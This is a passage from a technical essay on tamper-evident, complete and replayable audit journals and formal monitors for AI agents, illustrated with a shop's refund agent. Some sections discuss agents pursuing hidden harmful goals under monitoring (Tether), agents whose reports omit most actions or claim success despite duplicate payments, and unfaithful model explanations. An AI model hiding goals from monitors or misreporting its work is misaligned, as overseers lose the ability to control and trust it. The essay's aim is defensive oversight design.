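If somebody deletes entry 4, the last in the hash chain, the other three still form a valid chain ending in h3. *Bounded Loops* notes that no later row carries the last row's hash, and that the last row holds the final verdict on the agent's run. A Merkle tree has the same weakness. If the accountant's latest root covers six entries and somebody deletes the eighth, she will accept the remaining seven as a legitimate extension.

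The remedy is to send checkpoints, each containing a root and the number of entries, to somebody outside the shop. Once the accountant has a checkpoint for eight entries, a journal with seven fails her check. Entries written since the last checkpoint remain unprotected. The refund agent can reach its $500 daily limit within minutes, so with hourly checkpoints an attacker might erase the records of a whole day's refunds. Schneier and Kelsey describe this as a trade-off between how often the machine communicates and how often its owner expects break-ins. With a fast and reliable connection, the harness could send out every entry as it writes it.

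The checkpoints also need a schedule, because an attacker can stop sending them. If the accountant expects one every hour, she should treat a missing one as an alarm, though sometimes the cause will only be a network fault.

In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the harness finishes a journal by writing a closing entry and then erasing its last key. An attacker who cuts the finished journal after entry 2 cannot write a valid closing entry as entry 3, because its tag would require A[3]. The shortened journal therefore looks interrupted. While a journal is still in use, it normally has no closing entry, so the lack of one is not evidence of a cut.

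In Certificate Transparency, a log that accepts a certificate also returns a signed timestamp as a receipt. Anyone who has seen the timestamp can later request an inclusion proof, and failure to supply one is evidence that the log omitted or removed the certificate. Similarly, the payment service could require a signed receipt from the journal before paying each refund, then request the inclusion proof the next day. This works only if the payment service's operators agree to these checks.

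### Different journals for different auditors

A dishonest shop could show the payment service a journal that includes the $300 refund and show the tax inspector another that omits it. Each journal has its own series of roots, and every inclusion and consistency proof is valid within its series, so neither auditor can detect this split view alone. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a misbehaving log can do the same in Certificate Transparency. They conclude that each log must be treated as a trusted third party, and they leave remedies outside their specification.

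The two auditors can expose the shop by comparing roots. If they have different signed roots for the same number of entries, the signatures prove that the shop committed to both. If the numbers differ, they can ask for a consistency proof between the two roots, which the shop cannot produce without a hash collision. Crosby and Wallach require clients to pass on every root they receive, so that some auditor checks each one. They also assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible. *Cryptographic Verifiability for Voter Registration Systems* (2025) similarly assumes that a public register has at least one honest auditor in every period. Alternatively, the shop could publish its roots where all auditors see the same thing, such as in a newspaper.

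Proofs about these protocols differ in how much of the log they model. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023) models the tree and both kinds of proof precisely. An earlier analysis of Certificate Transparency treated the log as a trusted database, and so assumed much of what needed to be proved. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) models clients that forward the roots they receive to a monitor. This lets the monitor detect a split view but does not stop a misbehaving log from creating one, so a client may rely on the false version before the monitor detects it.

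Witnesses can act earlier. *Merkle Tree Certificate Post-Quantum PKI for Kubernetes and Cloud-Native 5G/B5G Core* (2026) describes cosigners that verify a consistency proof before they sign a new checkpoint. An honest witness stores the last root it signed and rejects any root that doesn't extend it. If there are *n* witnesses and auditors accept only roots with at least *k* signatures, two conflicting roots need at least 2*k* signatures in total. At least 2*k* − *n* witnesses must therefore have signed both roots, and all of those witnesses are dishonest.

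| Signatures required, out of 5 witnesses | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Offline witnesses that stop all new checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Four signatures seem reasonable for the shop if refunds don't have to wait for the checkpoint, since a delayed checkpoint is then less serious than a forged one.

A timestamping service certifies that a root existed at a certain time, but it would also certify a conflicting root, so it is not a witness in this sense. Publishing roots on a blockchain helps more because anybody can see both roots, but the auditors must know in advance where the shop publishes and look there for conflicting entries.

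Schneier and Kelsey suggest a measure that takes fewer resources for organizations with several machines. Each machine regularly records in its own log the current hash of another machine's chain. If the shop runs two copies of the harness, an attacker who rewrites one journal also has to alter the other. This doesn't protect against the shop's owner, who controls both.

### Journals built for agents

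Most recent designs for agents' journals combine these older mechanisms. *Right to History* (2026) applies a log in the style of Certificate Transparency to agents' actions. *NovaFabric* (2026) seals the record of each agent session with a signature and a trusted timestamp, and explicitly builds on existing methods instead of inventing a signing scheme. They differ mainly in what they leave to the operator and in the support they give for their claims:

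| Design | Mechanism | Protection outside the journal | Basis of the integrity claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Verifiability-First Agents* | Signed receipts | None specified | Assertion |
| *Bounded Loops* | Hash chain | Depends on who holds the head | Written proof, given a secure hash |
| *aiAuthZ* | Hash chain | The operator can copy the head to an outside store | Described construction, with its limit stated |
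| *NovaFabric* | Signatures and a Merkle log | Trusted timestamp | Established constructions |
| *Agent Flight Recorder* | Merkle trees | Roots on a blockchain | Design goal, with an implementation |

The third column matters most for an organization that has to convince outsiders. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders must still trust the operator if an append-only log runs within the operator's trust domain. *aiAuthZ* likewise states that a privileged user can rewrite its whole table, and that only an external copy of the head would reveal the change.

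Unlike certificate logs, agents' journals may contain data that customers ask the shop to delete, but deleting an entry would break the chain. In *aiAuthZ*, the row hashes cover digests of the content instead of the encrypted content itself, so the system can erase the content, record the erasure as a new row and leave the chain intact. Anyone who guessed the erased text could confirm the guess against the remaining digest, so short entries again need a random number, which the system has to erase with the text.

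Conversations can also branch when a user goes back to an earlier message and continues differently, which creates two histories with the same beginning. In an ordinary transparency log, this would be evidence of fraud. *VCT* (2026), a system for verifiable transcripts of conversations with language models, therefore distinguishes branches that the user created from conflicting histories that the provider shows to the user's different devices. The devices detect conflicting histories by exchanging roots signed by both the user and the provider. For the refund agent, it is simpler to keep one linear journal and record each return to an earlier message as a new entry, since a payment made on an abandoned branch has still left the shop's account.

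## Whether the journal records everything that happened

The journal passes the manager's check against the auditor's latest checkpoint. Nobody has changed, removed or reordered an entry, but the journal has no entry for the $300 payment. The harness never wrote one, and hash chains and Merkle trees protect only entries that exist.

Commercial audit logs have had such gaps. In July 2025, the security researcher Zack Korman found that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can open a company's files, sometimes returned a file's contents without recording this in the audit log (Pistachio, *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*). Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports more specifically that the audit event for the conversation omitted the file's name. A company searching its log for everyone who had opened a leaked file could therefore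 have missed the person responsible. Microsoft reportedly fixed the flaw that August and chose not to notify customers, according to the AI Incident Database's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Allegedly Allowed File Access Without Audit Log Entry*.

### What a complete journal contains

A journal is complete if it contains everything that it had to record, so somebody has to specify what that is. Amir-Mohammadian, Chong and Skalka (2016), in *Correct Audit Logging*, use a logging specification, a function LS that takes a trace and returns the information the log should hold. They then compare this with the information in the actual log L, where ≤ means "contains no more information than":

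```
sound:      info(L) ≤ LS(trace)      the log holds nothing unjustified
complete:   LS(trace) ≤ info(L)      the log lacks nothing required
```

Suppose the shop's specification requires the journal to record the order and amount of every refund paid, and the agent pays $80 on order A and $300 on order B. A journal that lists only the $80 refund is sound but incomplete. If it lists both refunds but also lists as paid a $40 refund that the engine refused, it is complete but unsound. Both properties matter, because an empty journal is always sound and a journal that lists every conceivable refund is always complete.

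The specification must also be possible to carry out. No system can follow the rule "Record every refund that the customer never disputes", because a dispute could always come later. Amir-Mohammadian and colleagues therefore require that a finite part of the trace determine each piece of information the log must contain. They prove that, under this condition, keeping the log sound and complete at every step is a safety property.

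### Inserting the log statements automatically

Programmers usually write log statements by hand and can forget one. Amir-Mohammadian and colleagues instead use a rewriting program that inserts the statements according to the specification. Their example is a hospital where staff can "break the glass" in an emergency to open records they normally can't see, and the system must log every record they read afterwards. A similar specification for the shop, based on Rule 4, is to record every message that the agent sends after reading an identity document. The rewriter then changes two functions:

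```
read_id(customer):       remember this call
                         run the original code
send(recipient, text):   remember this call
                         if the specification and the remembered calls
                            require an entry for this call, write it
                         run the original code
```

To prove that the log is correct, we first show that the program keeps a list of exactly the calls to these two functions that appear in the trace. At the start, there are no calls and the list is empty. Each call then adds itself to the list before doing anything else, and no other code changes the list. The specification depends only on these calls, so it requires the same entries whether we apply it to the list or to the whole trace. The log therefore contains exactly the required entries. A second theorem shows that the inserted code doesn't otherwise change what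 the program does.

The proof holds even if a hostile programmer wrote the original code to evade logging, provided the code is valid. It assumes that the compiler, the rewriter and the runtime are correct. *Correct Audit Logging in Concurrent Systems with Negative Triggers* (Amir-Mohammadian, 2021) extends the approach to concurrent programs and to specifications that depend on something not having happened, such as a refund with no earlier approval.

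The program writes the entry before the original code runs, so the entry shows only that the program called `send`, not that the message arrived. The mathematical model also leaves out crashes. In the researchers' tool for OpenMRS, a medical records system, a separate thread works out which entries are due while the main program continues. If the computer fails before the thread finishes, a doctor may have read a record that is missing from the log. Their design also lets the program wait until it has stored the entry, which slows it somewhat.

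### Payments that bypass the journal

The rewriter can't insert a log statement into code it doesn't process. If a script pays the $300 directly, complete mediation and journal completeness both fail. *Agent Flight Recorder* divides its log into periods called epochs. Its checks can detect a missing epoch, but not a missing event within one. The paper suggests running the gateway in protected hardware that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. This makes a bypass harder, but an attacker who stole the hardware's signing key could still fake the proof.

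An auditor can't detect the omission by studying the journal alone, because the journal would be identical if the payment had never happened. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a log's integrity doesn't establish its completeness, and recommends comparing the log in both directions with an independent record that every relevant action must reach. For the shop, this record could be the payment service's list. Every payment on the list needs a journal entry, and every journal entry marked as paid needs a payment on the list. The $300 payment fails this comparison because it has no journal entry.

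Completeness also affects whether the manager can show that somebody broke a rule. If the journal contains no approval for the $300, nobody may have approved it, or the harness may have lost the approval. Zhao treats a missing approval as proof of a violation only if the record of approvals is complete for that period. Otherwise, the claim that a human approved every large refund is undecidable.

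*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving a request also issue signed receipts for it. The paper points out that whoever stores the receipts may return only some of them, and that checking the signatures on those doesn't reveal whether any are missing. An owner can download the whole log and search it herself, or have the service send receipts to several independent logs, so that hiding one requires all the log operators to collude.

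The agent's own report is a poor substitute for any of these records because it usually leaves out most of what the agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares agents' final reports with the logs of 5,115 sessions and finds that the reports mentioned 9.4% of the actions on average. This doesn't show that the agents were hiding anything, since the median session had 59 actions and a report with four claims can't cover them all.

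### A crash in the middle of a refund

Suppose every payment does go through the harness, and the engine has just allowed refund(B, $300). The harness has to pay the money and write an entry, and the computer may crash between the two:

| Order of steps | State after the crash | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, then write "paid" | Payment without an entry | The harness pays again after restarting |
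| Write "paid", then pay | Entry without a payment | The customer waits for money that the journal shows as paid |

Neither order is safe, because the harness can't update its own disk and the payment service's records in one indivisible step. The usual solution is to write two entries:

```
1.  write intent(id, refund(B, $300)) and wait until it is on disk
2.  send the payment request, including id
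3.  write outcome(id, reply) and wait until it is on disk
```

The invariant is that every payment request sent has an intent on disk, so a payment made this way can never be missing from the journal entirely. It holds because step 1 finishes writing the intent to disk before step 2 sends the request, no step removes an entry, and a crash erases memory but not the disk. A denial needs only one entry because no payment follows it.

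After a restart, the recovery program sorts the refunds into three groups:

- If a refund has no intent, the harness never sent a request for it.
- If it has an intent and an outcome, the refund is finished.
- If it has only an intent, the result is unknown.

In the last case, *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for agents, abandons the intent and releases the reserved budget only if it can certify that sending had not started. Otherwise it keeps the budget reserved or treats it as spent, and leaves the outcome unknown. It never takes a timeout, a missing reply or a crash as evidence that nothing happened.

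The recovery program can also rebuild the day's refund total by adding up all of that day's intents except those with a confirmed outcome of "not paid". The unknown $300 then counts towards the $500 limit, so the total may be too high but never too low. The recovery program may itself crash, so to make it safe to run again, it should never delete an intent and should write an outcome only once it knows what happened.

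*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tests such a scheme by injecting ten kinds of fault into an agent runtime, with 7,513 trials on Windows and as many on Linux. The full version checks authorization, reserves the action, marks it as in progress, records its completion, and queries the target system after a crash. On each platform, it repeated none of 200 actions after crashes and replays, while each of the simpler versions repeated 117. Without the ledger of intents and outcomes, all 170 completed actions in the relevant tests lacked a final record. With the ledger but without the query, the software could not determine the outcome in any of 100 crashes that followed a completed action.

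The full version processed about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. It also could not finish an action without stored evidence, so when Xu made evidence writes fail, 75 of 100 trials remained unresolved. The target was a small database that Xu controlled, and the trials reused 96 recorded model responses. The counts are good evidence that each mechanism works, but they don't measure how often the shop's own refunds would fail.

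### When the payment service doesn't answer

A request can also go unanswered without a crash. Suppose the harness sends the $300 refund at noon and the connection times out. The harness could request a list of recent payments from the payment service and try again if the refund isn't there. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live* (Li, 2026) proves that this is not always safe.

Suppose the network lost the request in one case and delayed it in another, so that the service will process it at 12:10. Until then, the service's list is the same in both cases. A harness that eventually pays the customer in the first case must send the request again at some point, say at 12:05. It will then also send the request again in the second case, and the customer will receive $600. If the service guaranteed that no request takes effect more than five minutes after it is sent and that its list is at most one minute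 out of date, the harness could wait six minutes and then check, but few services document such limits.

The harness can retry safely if the service accepts an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the service recognize repeated requests and process only one. The harness resends the request with the same key until it gets a reply. The key ensures that at most one request takes effect, and retrying ensures that at least one does, provided the service eventually answers. The harness must record the key in the intent entry before the first attempt, because generating a new key after a crash could cause a second refund. If the service deletes keys after a day, recovery also has to finish within that day. Without keys or a reliable query, the refund's outcome stays unknown until a person determines it, for example from the bank statement.

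Li tested nine models on six simulated services, in 25,930 runs. When the service had acted and only its reply was lost, frontier models repeated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they checked first. When the request was still on its way, they repeated the action in 56% of runs. Making keys available for every action lowered the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%, and none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported completing the task, so the shop can't rely on the model to notice duplicates.

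The key should come from the intent's identifier, not just the request's contents. Two $20 refunds on the same order have identical contents, but both may be legitimate if two cables were missing. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, examined 143 cases in which an agent's code failed after some of its actions had taken effect. The agent's recovery did harm in 30 of them, and in two thirds of those it duplicated an action. Keys based on contents would have matched all the harmful actions in only 14 to 18 of the 30. They would also have matched actions that the task required in 30 cases. Other recoveries deleted data or ordered the wrong product, which no key can prevent.

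### What verified storage adds

The invariant for intents depends on entries actually being on disk when the system treats them as saved. Operating systems and disks hold recent writes in temporary memory and may save them in a different order, so a crash can lose an entry or leave only part of one. *Using Crash Hoare Logic for Certifying the FSCQ File System* (Chen, Ziegler and colleagues, 2015) presents a file system with a Coq proof that covers crashes. Each procedure's specification includes a crash condition, which describes every state the disk may be in if the computer stops partway through. The useful theorem for the journal would be that after a crash and recovery, it is either unchanged or contains the whole new entry.

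FSCQ achieves this with its own log. It first copies the planned changes to a separate area of the disk, then writes one block that marks them as committed, and only then applies them. If the system crashes before that block is written, recovery ignores the copies. If it crashes afterward, recovery applies the changes again, which does no harm even if FSCQ had already applied some of them.

Later work covers faster systems. Chen, Chajed and colleagues (2017) verified DFSCQ, which includes a precise specification of fsync, the command programs use to save their writes to disk. *GoJournal* (Chajed, Tassarotti and colleagues, 2021) is a verified storage layer that several threads can use at once.

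These proofs still assume that the disk writes each block completely or not at all, saves its data when told to, and doesn't corrupt it later. FSCQ also relies on the Linux kernel and on the Haskell compiler and runtime. *Finding Crash-Consistency Bugs with Bounded Black-Box Crash Testing* (Mohan, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) reports that FSCQ could lose data in a crash because of a bug in the unverified code connecting Haskell to C. The shop could detect a lost intent by comparing the journal with the payment service's list, whether the file system or the disk was at fault, but only after the money had gone. That comparison is much easier to set up than a verified file system.

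### Recomputing each verdict

Once an auditor knows what the agent did, she may want to check that the engine decided correctly. A journal is replayable if she can recompute every verdict from the journal alone:

```
for every decision entry d in the journal:
    engine(policy, action, state) = verdict
    with the engine version, policy version, action, state
    and verdict that d records
```

Take the denied refund(D, $40) from the earlier trace, when the agent had already refunded $480 that day:

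| What the entry must store | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Policy version | The manager has since raised the limit to $600, so the replay returns allow |
| Decision state | The auditor can't tell whether the total was $480 or $80 |
| Exact arguments | She knows the order but not the amount |
| Engine version | A later release fixed a bug and gives a different verdict |

The journal can store each policy's text once and refer to it by its hash. If a rule depends on the time, the entry must include the time the engine used. The engine must also be deterministic. If a language model helps approve refunds, the journal has to record the model's answer as a fact, because a second call might give a different one.

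*Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes between whether a log mentions an action and whether it contains enough detail to reconstruct it. A log might record that an agent queried a database but omit the query. The signed receipts Gupta proposes have this weakness because they contain hashes of the arguments, and an auditor can't compute a verdict from hashes.

A matching verdict shows that the engine was consistent with its recorded inputs, but those inputs may have been wrong. If the harness gave the engine a total of $80 when the agent had really refunded $480, the replay would also return `allow`. The auditor can catch this by recomputing the total from the earlier entries, if none are missing. She should also use a different engine for the replay, such as Cedar's Lean model, because the original engine would repeat its bugs.

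For rules about sequences of events, a verified checker can replace the second engine. The program WhyMon monitors streams of time-stamped events and gives a proof of each verdict. *A Verified Proof Checker for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Herasimau, Huerta y Munive and colleagues, 2026) presents a verified program that checks these proofs. WhyMon is unverified, but if the checker accepts its proof, the verdict is correct for the recorded events.

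### GhostDrift's replay proof

The Japanese company GhostDrift (2026) announced in May that it had published a Lean proof for ADIC, its system for recording AI decisions so that outsiders can replay them. The company claims in its press release that ADIC records the "full decision pathway" of an AI system, but the published theorem covers much less.

According to the description of GhostDrift's *ADIC R-SOUND Replay Verification* repository, the main theorem is that any certificate the checker accepts is semantically valid. The accompanying paper, *Verifier Closure for Fixed-Core Interval Programs*, defines semantic validity. A certificate records a calculation with intervals, which are ranges of possible values, and the calculation may use six operations: addition, subtraction, multiplication, inverse, square root and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If the checker accepts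 the certificate, exactly one calculation with real numbers matches it, and the results of that calculation satisfy the stated constraints. The checker uses only whole-number arithmetic and takes time proportional to the length of the record.

For the refund agent, such a certificate could show that $480 plus $40 is $520, which exceeds the limit, but not that $480 was the correct total or that the harness refused the payment. The theorem covers only calculations without branches or loops, so it doesn't apply to a general policy engine. It also doesn't cover language models, which typically use exponentials as well as the six operations.

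The paper treats the link between the certified mathematics and the deployed program as a separate assumption, so a valid certificate could describe a calculation that the AI system never performed. The theorem also doesn't require every decision to have a certificate. GhostDrift acknowledges in the repository that it does not aim to verify an entire deployed system. The proof seems useful for enforcing numerical limits, which the company's first planned application, pharmaceutical cold-chain logistics, may well need, but it doesn't support the press release's broader claim about AI decisions.

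### False replies and stated reasons

Even a complete and replayable journal can contain false statements. If the payment service replies "paid" and the bank later rejects the transfer, the journal has correctly recorded a reply that turned out to be wrong. A signature from the payment service would prove that the service sent the reply, but not that the customer received the money.

The journal may also contain the model's reason for proposing a refund, such as "the customer's photo shows a broken lamp". The model wrote this text too, and nothing in the journal can establish that it describes what led to the decision. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. An auditor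 can still check whether a photo was on file and shows a broken lamp. If so, the refund was justified, whatever caused the model to propose it.

### What Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow" the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The Act lists minimum contents, such as the period of each use and the database searched, only for certain biometric identification systems. According to Zhao, the duty applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

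Article 12 therefore requires much less than the properties defined above. It doesn't require a company to prove that the log is complete, record intents before actions, or log enough detail to recompute a verdict. Zhao adds that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about a system, so a company has to decide this before it makes the claim. An online shop's refund agent is probably not a high-risk system, but an agent that decides whether customers may pay in instalments could be, because it may have to assess their creditworthiness.

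## Where verification stops: the model's own behaviour

Even if the shop's engine applies the policy correctly, the policy matches the manager's intent and the journal is complete, the agent may still refund the wrong customer. Some harms get through because no monitor can enforce the property that would rule them out, and others because nobody can write that property down.

### What a monitor can enforce

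The simplest monitor watches a run and can intervene only by halting it. Schneider (2000) showed that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, a result that Sistla and colleagues cite as a limit on Tether.

A monitor that works by halting runs can enforce a policy exactly only if the policy is a safety property, meaning that every violation begins with a finite sequence of steps that nothing later can put right. Suppose a run breaks the policy. The monitor must halt it at some point, based only on the steps so far and the action about to happen, so it will also halt every other run that begins the same way. If one of those runs would have gone on to satisfy the policy, the monitor has stopped a permitted run.

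Rule 3 qualifies, but "every customer eventually gets an answer" does not, because it is a liveness property. If a monitor halts the agent, the agent can no longer answer. If the monitor waits for a violation, it never intervenes, because an answer could still come later.

There are even some safety properties that the monitor can't enforce. If the shop adds a two-day deadline, the monitor can detect a late answer but can't prevent it, because the deadline will pass even if the monitor halts the agent.

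A policy engine is more powerful than Schneider's monitor, since it can refuse one action and let the loop continue. Edit automata, a later theoretical model, can also insert actions. As the two-day deadline approaches, such a monitor could send the customer a standard message saying that an employee will reply. It could also delay actions. If the shop wants a confirmation email to follow every refund, the monitor can hold the refund until the agent proposes the email, then release both. A monitor that can only halt the loop can't enforce this property, because a refund without an email is not yet a violation.

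Both techniques have limits. If the agent has to write an email before the payment happens, the email can't include the payment's reference number. Somebody must write the inserted message in advance, so it can acknowledge the customer's question but not answer it.

### Secrets and pairs of runs

"The output reveals nothing about the secret" is a different kind of property, because no single run can satisfy or violate it. Suppose Rule 4 didn't exist, and the agent read customer E's identity document, then told her her parcel would arrive on Tuesday. If the agent says "Tuesday" to customers over sixty and "Wednesday" to everyone else, anyone who sees the message learns her age group. To detect this, we have to compare the run with one where the document was different. Clarkson and Schneider (2010) call properties of sets of runs hyperproperties.

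We can prove that ordinary code doesn't leak secrets by considering two copies of the program running side by side, with the same public inputs and different secrets, and showing by induction that their outputs always match. This proof fails for a model that has read the confidential document, because under the arbitrary-model assumption its output could be anything, including the document's contents. The proof works if the model that writes to the customer never receives the document.

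A monitor can instead enforce a stricter safety property that excludes the leak. Rule 4 does this by forbidding every outside message once the agent has read a document. This also stops the shop from sending harmless messages. Replacing a hyperproperty with something a monitor can check usually rules out some harmless behaviour.

### A permitted refund to the wrong customer

Suppose a customer asks for her money back on order 1182, and the agent confuses it with order 1128 and refunds $95 to a stranger. Rule 1 permits refunds of up to $100, and the daily total is low. The engine returns the correct verdict, the payment matches the approved action, and the journal records the payment accurately.

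The shop can prevent part of this. The harness has a record of which account the customer has logged in to, so the engine can require that the order belong to that account. It can also check that the courier has delivered the parcel. Each condition precisely defines another part of what counts as "a good refund".

It is harder to prove anything about whether the lamp arrived broken, because the shop's systems have no record of that fact. A photo is evidence, but nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a broken lamp. Whether to make an exception for a customer who complained a week late is a matter of judgement, and two experienced employees might disagree. A theorem about that decision would need a definite right answer, and there may not be one.

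The manager uses a language model for these decisions because she can't write a function that returns the right answer in every case. If she could, the engine could enforce it. Proved limits still cap the loss from bad decisions at $500 a day, but they don't make the decisions better.

Agents that write software raise the same problem. A policy can say which files the agent may edit, but a permitted edit can still introduce a flaw. Exact specifications exist for some code, such as a function that must return its input list in sorted order, but a request to "make the checkout faster" leaves out nearly everything the change must not break. Even with an exact specification, it may be impossible to tell whether the code meets it. As Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) note in *BEAVER*, whether code has a property such as security is undecidable in general, which means that no program can answer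 the question correctly for all code. Tests or a proof may settle it for a particular change, but the policy engine checks only whether the agent wrote to a permitted file.

### How much harm Tether blocked

The evaluation of Tether gives some idea of how much harm a formal monitor can catch. Sistla and colleagues used recorded runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest (system administration) and LinuxArena (software engineering). The agent did an ordinary task in every run, and in the harmful runs it also pursued a hidden harmful goal. The team compared Tether with Auto Mode, a Claude Code feature in which a language model reviews each command.

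| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked, MonitoringBenchHonest | Harmless runs blocked, LinuxArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 5 of 218 | 69 of 1,372 |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 | 77 of 218 | 78 of 1,372 |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 307 of 344 | 32 of 218 | 23 of 1,372 |

Tether blocked every harmful run and 74 of the 1,590 harmless ones, or 4.7%. With the same policy, Auto Mode blocked 3.5% of harmless runs overall but let 37 harmful runs through.

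The perfect score applies to a selected set of runs. The team left out runs that it couldn't replay to the end or whose outside services it couldn't imitate. From the rest, it kept only those in which every action ran in the foreground and was of a kind that Tether can trace and model, so the 344 harmful runs are ones Tether was built to handle. Because the comparison with Auto Mode uses the same set, it doesn't measure how well a language model judges runs that Tether can't handle.

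The runs were also recordings, so no agent could respond to a refusal, as in the test of the medical-records policy. In live runs, attackers and honest agents could both try another way, so more attacks and more honest tasks would probably succeed.

The false-alarm rate is likely to be higher on new tasks. The team had a language model draft the policy, ran each draft on benchmark traces, and had the model revise it until it satisfied its invariants without blocking too many harmless runs. The 4.7% therefore partly measures how well the policy fits data that helped to shape it. However, the team set each task's permissions using only the description of the ordinary task, not the harmful goals.

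Sistla and colleagues consider 57 of the 74 false alarms justified. In 50 of them, the agent edited a protected file without being asked to, and in seven it contacted a host that the task hadn't declared. An owner might want to refuse these actions whatever the agent's purpose.

Even a low false-positive rate matters when attacks are rare. If one run in a thousand is harmful, a monitor with Tether's measured rates would block that run and about 47 harmless ones. Only about 2% of the blocked runs would be attacks, and a person who has to review them all may start approving them without looking.

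Some runs need a judgement about content that no formal monitor can make. Sistla and colleagues put the share of these runs at 28.2% on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena, and give harmful changes to code in a permitted file as an example. They report no counts. They also do not make clear whether the percentages are of all the runs they could replay or only of those outside the main test, but the share is too large to treat as an exception either way.

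Other runs used databases or background processes, whose effects Tether can't yet model. A stricter policy can stop these runs and prompt the user, but it will also interrupt honest agents that need a database.

### A theorem that assumes faithful translation

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) claims a provable defence even when the model itself is the adversary. Its system, ePCA, requires the agent to submit each action as a typed record. A fixed program translates the record into a logical formula, and the solver Z3 checks whether the formula is consistent with the current state and a set of safety axioms. The system runs the action if the formula is consistent and refuses it otherwise.

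The paper's main example is a transfer agent with a limit of 500, almost the same as Rule 3. If a transfer would take the total above 500, its formula contradicts the axiom, so Z3 returns "unsat" and the transfer does not go through.

The theorem states that every state the system can reach satisfies the axioms. The proof is by induction on the steps of a run, like the earlier proof for the refund total. The paper calls such contradictions logical paradoxes and appeals to Gödel's and Turing's theorems on the limits of logic and computation. But the proof doesn't use those theorems, and the contradiction in the transfer example is an ordinary arithmetic one.

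The proof depends on an assumption called "Structured Intent Fidelity", which means that the executed action does exactly what its formula describes and has no other effects. If the bank charges a fee that the formula omits, the account can lose more than 500 even though the theorem still holds for the formula. The assumption requires both that the translation is correct and that the action has no effects outside the formula, and the solver cannot check either condition.

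The word "intent" is also misleading. The theorem requires the record to match the effect, but it doesn't depend on why the model proposed the action. A record for a $95 refund to a fraudster translates correctly, satisfies every axiom and runs. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier shows only that no action breaks the stated axioms, not that no unsafe behaviour occurs. They consider the method better suited to a short list of absolute rules than to broad commercial constraints.

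Checking only that the formula is satisfiable creates another risk. It shows that at least one outcome is consistent with the axioms, but safety requires that no possible outcome break them. The two conditions are equivalent when the record and the state fix every value, as in the transfer example. But if the harness fails to supply the amount already transferred, Z3 can set it to 0 and find the formula satisfiable, and the payment goes through unless another check rejects the incomplete state. It is safer to search for a violation, as the earlier policy checks do, and run the action only if none exists. A missing amount then leads to a refusal, because Z3 can set it to 500 and find a violation.

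In the experiments, ePCA stopped every attack and allowed every legitimate transfer for the five models that produced valid runs. The rule-based system in the comparison often failed, but it evaluated each transfer separately, so it couldn't add them up. A Cedar policy supplied with a running total would also have stopped the split transfers. The speed comparison is uneven too, because the 0.44 milliseconds for ePCA covers only the solver, while the 15 seconds for a language-model judge covers its whole answer. The paper describes the experiments as illustrations of the mechanism, not as a measure of security.

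### Bounds on the probability of a violation

When no exact rule can establish a fact, a monitor can use a classifier, such as one that estimates the probability that a document contains personal data. Any guarantee is then about the probability of a violation.

The simplest approach treats a fact as true if its probability exceeds some threshold, but this can miss the combined risk of several facts. Suppose a request to an outside service draws on two messages, and the classifier gives a 45% chance that one names a confidential client and a 25% chance that the other does. With a threshold of 50%, both messages count as safe. The chance that at least one names the client is about 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70% if they are not.

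Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, calculate the highest risk consistent with the individual probabilities. Their worked example also applies to the shop. A customer's record contains sensitive data with probability 0.9, and a file of notes contains some with probability 0.2. The agent runs the record through a redaction tool that fails with probability 0.1, then appends the notes and sends the result to an outside company. Sensitive data leaks if the record contains some and the tool fails, or if the notes contain some.

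```
independent:   0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09       0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272
worst case:    min(0.9, 0.1) = 0.1    0.1 + 0.2               = 0.300
```

In the worst case for the record, the tool fails only on documents that really are sensitive. In the worst case for the combined file, the record and the notes never leak together, so their risks add up in full. If the shop refuses to send anything with a risk of 30% or more, it blocks the message when it uses the worst-case calculation but sends it when it assumes independence.

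Failures are often not independent. If the redaction tool has a failure rate of 0.1 and the agent runs it twice on the same file, multiplying the rates gives a 0.01 risk that both runs fail. But if the tool missed a passport number the first time, it will probably miss it again, so the true risk stays close to 0.1.

An exact worst-case calculation has to cover every combination of true and false facts, and each added fact doubles the number of combinations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use an approximation that uses only the probabilities of single facts and of pairs. They prove that the approximation never gives a lower risk than the exact calculation. On two benchmarks of agent runs, it took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average.

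In those tests, the method blocked every action that the exact worst-case calculation would block, as the theorem guarantees. The more informative result is that at least 98.3% of its refusals at each threshold agreed with the exact calculation. The researchers chose the classifier and redaction probabilities at random and excluded runs with more than 12 input facts and rules. The experiment therefore shows that the approximation is close on small cases, but it doesn't measure how many real leaks the method would prevent.

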